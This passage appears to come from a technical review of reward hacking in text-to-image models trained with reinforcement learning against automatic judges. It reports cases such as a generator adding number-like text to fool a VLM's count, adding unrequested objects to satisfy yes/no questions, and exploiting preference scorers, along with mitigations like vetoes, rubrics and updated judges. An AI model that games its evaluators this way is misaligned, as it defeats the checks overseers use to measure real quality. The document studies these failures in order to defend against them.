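The reward rises in every row, but the share of correct pictures rises at first and then collapses. This judge is an excellent training target when the penalty is moderate, but training on it ruins the generator when the penalty is weak. Real training rarely reaches the optimum in the formula, but training longer with a weak penalty moves the generator in the same direction.

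### The written number, an early case

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, reported an early case with a VLM as the judge. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 using LLaVA, an open VLM released that year. LLaVA described each picture, and the reward was the BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, between the description and the prompt.

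This worked for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the generator had never drawn correctly before training. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the reward was not designed to encourage this. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human activities mostly appear as cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily.

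They also tried prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to add writing that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. The published example has "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA apparently relied on the writing to describe the picture, so its description came closer to a prompt for six turtles.

This case is dated because LLaVA was much weaker than today's VLMs and the reward came from a general description, without any question about the count. The researchers published it as an example and did not report how often it happened. They used no KL penalty and picked by hand the last version of each generator before its images deteriorated. An object detector that counts boxes would have given no credit for the writing, though it has other weaknesses that training could exploit.

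### One generator and four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared several kinds of judge in January 2026. They trained Janus-Pro, the generator used in T2I-R1, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: the preference scorer HPS, an object detector, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and HPS together with the detector. They tracked eight automatic scores during training.

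| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Change in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetics | Detector, yes/no judge | Oversaturated colours, striking backgrounds |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, aesthetics, technical quality | Simpler scenes centred on the objects |
| Yes/no judge | Yes/no judge | HPS, aesthetics, technical quality | Simpler scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and detector | Both, moderately | No clear pattern reported | Still oversaturated |

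The scenes become simpler because a plain background makes an object easier to detect, and neither the detector nor the yes/no judge scores an image higher for an interesting setting. A cow in an empty field also fully matches the prompt "a photo of a cow". The images lose variety and realism, which these rewards were not meant to measure.

The researchers tracked eight scores, including VQAScore, which none of the generators trained on. VQAScore did not rise consistently with any reward. This is surprising for the yes/no judge, which, like VQAScore, scores the whole prompt by the probability of a "yes" answer. The generator may have learned to raise one particular VLM's score, or VQAScore may have missed real improvements. Human ratings could have settled this, but the study has none. VQAScore did rise in T2I-R1, where Jiang and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro on three rewards together,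 so the lack of a rise is not inevitable.

### Pictures with visible defects

Whichever reward was used in training, the generators often produced badly formed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers detect such defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one defective picture for the same prompt.

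| Scorer | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Defective picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Yes/no judge | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The researchers' own addition, ArtifactReward, uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer whether a picture contains unrealistic defects. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A program repeatedly revised the wording of the question, using examples that the VLM had got wrong, and needed only about 200 labelled images. Because those images were of the same general kind as the test pairs, the result of 161 out of 202 may overstate how well the method would do on unfamiliar defects.

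The ties are weaker evidence against the detector and the yes/no judge than they seem. If a prompt asks for a wooden table and a fabric hat, and both pictures show them, a judge of faithfulness should give both the same score, even if one table has a crooked leg. When these two scorers did not tie, they scored the clean picture higher about three times out of four. HPS preferred the defective picture almost half the time, which counts more against it because it is supposed to reflect what people like.

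Some defects do make a picture unfaithful, however, and a faithfulness judge should lower its score for them. A human body with a bear's head is neither the person nor the bear a prompt might ask for, and a duplicated cup changes the count. The labels in this test record only which picture has a defect, so they do not show how many of the ties were mistakes about faithfulness. Each scorer tied the two pictures for a prompt about a bird above a pair of scissors, but the detector gave both pictures 1 and the yes/no judge gave both 0, so at least one scorer must have been badly wrong about the prompt.

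Under GRPO, a tie between a clean and a defective picture pushes the generator in neither direction, so the reward does nothing to stop defects that arise as side effects of other changes. If the scorer instead rates the defective picture higher, the reward trains the generator to produce more defects.

### What the defect reward changed

To test ArtifactReward in training, the researchers added it to each of their earlier rewards and evaluated the generators on WISE. This benchmark uses prompts that require background knowledge, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o scores the pictures. These are the results for the version of Janus-Pro with 1 billion parameters:

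| Reward | Consistency with the prompt | Same, with ArtifactReward | Realism | Same, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.242 | – | 0.355 | – |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.452 | 0.576 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.315 | 0.410 | 0.555 |
| Yes/no judge | 0.321 | 0.334 | 0.475 | 0.560 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.334 | 0.481 | 0.577 |

ArtifactReward clearly improved realism and slightly improved consistency. With HPS as the main reward, it also lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because it discouraged the oversaturated colours that HPS had encouraged.

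The table also gives only mixed support for the claim that the original rewards led to hacking. Even without ArtifactReward, every trained generator beat the untrained one on both consistency and realism, so these results alone would not show hacking by the stricter definition. The evidence for hacking is stronger in the version with 7 billion parameters, where training on HPS lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and training on the detector lowered it to 0.517. Training on the yes/no judge, the reward most like VQAScore, raised it to 0.580. On this benchmark, that reward did no visible harm to realism at either size, although other automatic scores of picture quality fell during training.

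### Training directly on questions about the prompt

Several projects in 2026 have used question-based scores as rewards. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* uses a version of VQAScore that averages the probability of Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering "yes" across several wordings of the question. The researchers found that it separated good and bad pictures for the same prompt more widely than PickScore, ImageReward or CLIPScore did. A wide spread does not show that the scores are correct, and neither does the high reward variance in RewardDance. *Lens* uses separate criteria for each prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini scores each criterion 1 or 0.

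The most informative comparisons with human judgments come from two studies that used rewards similar to DSG. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues used a language model to turn each of about 10,000 user prompts into an average of 18 yes/no questions. Qwen3.5-27B answered the questions during training, and the reward was the share answered "yes" under DSG's dependency rule.

The choice of judge mattered here because a generator earns no extra reward for correcting a wrong detail if the judge accepts wrong details as readily as correct ones. Qwen3.5-27B rejected more than four fifths of the details that a person had marked as wrong, while another candidate, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted about half of them.

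Training on the questions alone raised the faithfulness score by 8% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium and 6.8% for FLUX.1-dev, but did not improve the preference scores. For FLUX.1-dev, PickScore fell by 2.5%. Adding PickScore as a second reward raised both PickScore and the faithfulness score. Faithfulness rose by 10.5%, more than it did with the questions alone.

People then compared pictures from the combined version of Stable Diffusion with pictures from six other versions, casting 1,899 votes. They preferred the combined version to the untrained generator 55.9% of the time, which is only just distinguishable from an even split with roughly 300 votes per comparison. They preferred it to a generator trained on HPSv3 alone 63.0% of the time. The human test did not include the generator trained only on the questions, so the votes do not show whether people would have liked its pictures less.

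### The solid toy horse

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, continued this work in October with a stronger generator, FLUX.2-dev. They trained a preference scorer on about 5 million votes from a public arena and combined it with similar yes/no questions. Two closed VLMs then compared pictures from each trained generator with pictures from the untrained one:

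| Reward | Preferred by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Preferred by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the prompt only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus a check for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Final version | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Both VLMs judged the generator clearly worse after it was trained on the questions alone. Its images lost detail, and some no longer had the style or scenery specified in the prompt. Losing the style or scenery made the images less faithful to the prompt, even though faithfulness was the only thing the reward was meant to measure.

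A generator can also exploit decomposed questions. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on questions and preference also drew a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues explain that extra objects make the requested things easier to recognise. A question such as "Is there a toy horse?" would get a confident "yes", although the solid horse contradicts the prompt.

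To discourage such additions, they introduced a second list of questions, including one about whether the picture is free of prominent things the prompt did not request. The correct answer can be fixed at "yes" because the VLM that wrote the questions phrased each one so that "yes" means the picture complies. They applied this check only to the 31% of prompts that left little room for additions. Applying it to every prompt lowered the first VLM's preference from 64.2% to 60.5%, partly because the generator started removing harmless background detail.

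Live arena votes are available for the final version. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 points to 1,202, which corresponds to beating the untrained version in about 60% of direct comparisons. The two VLMs had estimated 57% and 66%, so human voters confirmed the gain in this case. However, the votes cover overall preference and again include no generator trained on the questions alone.

### Combining several rewards

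In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium on four combined scorers: PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. A VLM preferred the trained model's images to the original model's only 38.2% of the time. All four scorers had learned from human preferences, and the researchers think that combining them amplified a shared bias towards attractive pictures. Pairing PickScore with questions about the prompt worked better because the two measure different things.

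How the rewards enter the formula can matter too. The October study added detectors for two tricks that its generator had learned: putting garbled writing into pictures, and replacing a requested drawing style with photorealism. Simply adding a reward for avoiding these tricks worked badly. The researchers therefore used the detectors as a veto:

preference advantage after the veto = z − v × max(z, 0)

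Here z is the advantage from the preference scorer, and v is 1 if a detector finds a trick that matters for the prompt and 0 otherwise. If a detector flags garbled writing in a picture, an advantage of +1.2 drops to 0, but an advantage of −0.5 stays the same. Pictures get no bonus for avoiding the tricks, so training is less likely to teach the generator to exploit the detectors themselves.

The first VLM preferred the generator with the veto 63.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the version with an added reward and 64.2% for the generator without any detectors. The veto was thus a better way to use the detectors than the added reward, but these figures do not show that the detectors improved the pictures overall. The best result came from averaging the changes that training had made to the generators with and without the veto.

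### Writing the rules down

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, replaced a preference scorer with explicit rules. A VLM looked at 256 pairs of pictures for which people had stated a preference, explained each choice, and turned its explanations into general rules. Another VLM then gave each picture a yes-probability for every rule. With sⱼ for the probability on rule j and wⱼ for the rule's weight:

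reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_N s_N

A regression found the weights that best reproduced the human preferences and dropped rules that added little. The program repeated this several times, writing new rules for pairs the old ones had misranked.

A prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball illustrates the problem. After 500 training steps, a generator trained on HPSv3 drew a person the prompt hadn't requested and still got a high reward. The image scored low on the rules about prompt details and structure, which revealed the mistake.

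With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the rules also worked better than HPSv3 as a reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium. On the short prompts of the benchmark UniGenBench++, the model's score rose from 61.0 to 62.7 with rules learned from HPSv3's preference data, but fell to 58.8 with HPSv3 itself. On another benchmark, TIIF, it rose from 65.3 to 71.6 with the rules and to 68.8 with HPSv3. However, the rules barely changed the score for relations between objects on TIIF's short prompts (76.6 before, 76.2 after).

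In a human test, 30 people chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. They chose the picture from the generator trained on the rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported confidence interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, is about what you get if you treat all 600 choices as independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because there were only 20 prompts.

Readable rules make it easier to see why a picture got its reward, but the VLM still has to apply them correctly. With the learned rules, Qwen3-VL-8B picked the picture that experts preferred in 62.5% of pairs. Kao and colleagues report 26.5% for the same VLM scoring pictures without rules, but they count every tie as a mistake. Counting ties as half right raises the score without rules to 58.0%, which makes the improvement much smaller.

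### A judge that changes during training

A fixed judge keeps the same weaknesses throughout training. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore updated the judge as well. They started with PickScore as the judge and a set of reference pictures from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. Whenever the generator's pictures scored higher on average than the reference pictures, the team suspected hacking and retrained part of PickScore to give the reference pictures high scores and the generator's pictures low ones.

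The generator trained with an updated judge reached a PickScore of 22.78, up from 21.70 before training and almost the same as the 22.82 reached by one trained by Flow-GRPO on a fixed judge. Twelve expert evaluators preferred its pictures in 70% of comparisons on image quality. This is good evidence that updating the judge can prevent some of the damage that PickScore does not detect.

Mao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with the fixed judge, but the penalty limited PickScore to 21.84. They consider it hard to set, because a large penalty blocks improvement and a small one fails to prevent hacking. Liu and colleagues got better results with the penalty in their original Flow-GRPO experiments.

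Updating the judge in this way does not necessarily improve its ability to count. The judge learns to tell Qwen-Image's pictures from the generator's, and it can use any visible difference, such as texture or lighting. The reference pictures probably contain mistakes, since Qwen-Image failed to match every part of the prompt in most cases in the human study for GenEval 2. The method also cannot retrain rule-based judges such as GenEval's detector, so for those the researchers added a reward for similarity to the reference pictures.

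### Checking the pictures again

Arena votes and side-by-side choices can show whether people like a trained generator's pictures better overall. To check whether the pictures match their prompts, people need to answer separate questions about each new picture, as they did in the DreamSync study.

A random sample of pictures may miss a new trick, which can be rare at first. The highest-scoring pictures are worth checking separately, since any that the judge badly overrates are likely to be among them. People should also be free to report problems that no question covers. Ban and colleagues had to inspect 205 failures of their best early generator to discover the garbled writing and the drift to photorealism before they could build detectors for them. A generator trained with those detectors needs a new inspection, because they cover only those two tricks.
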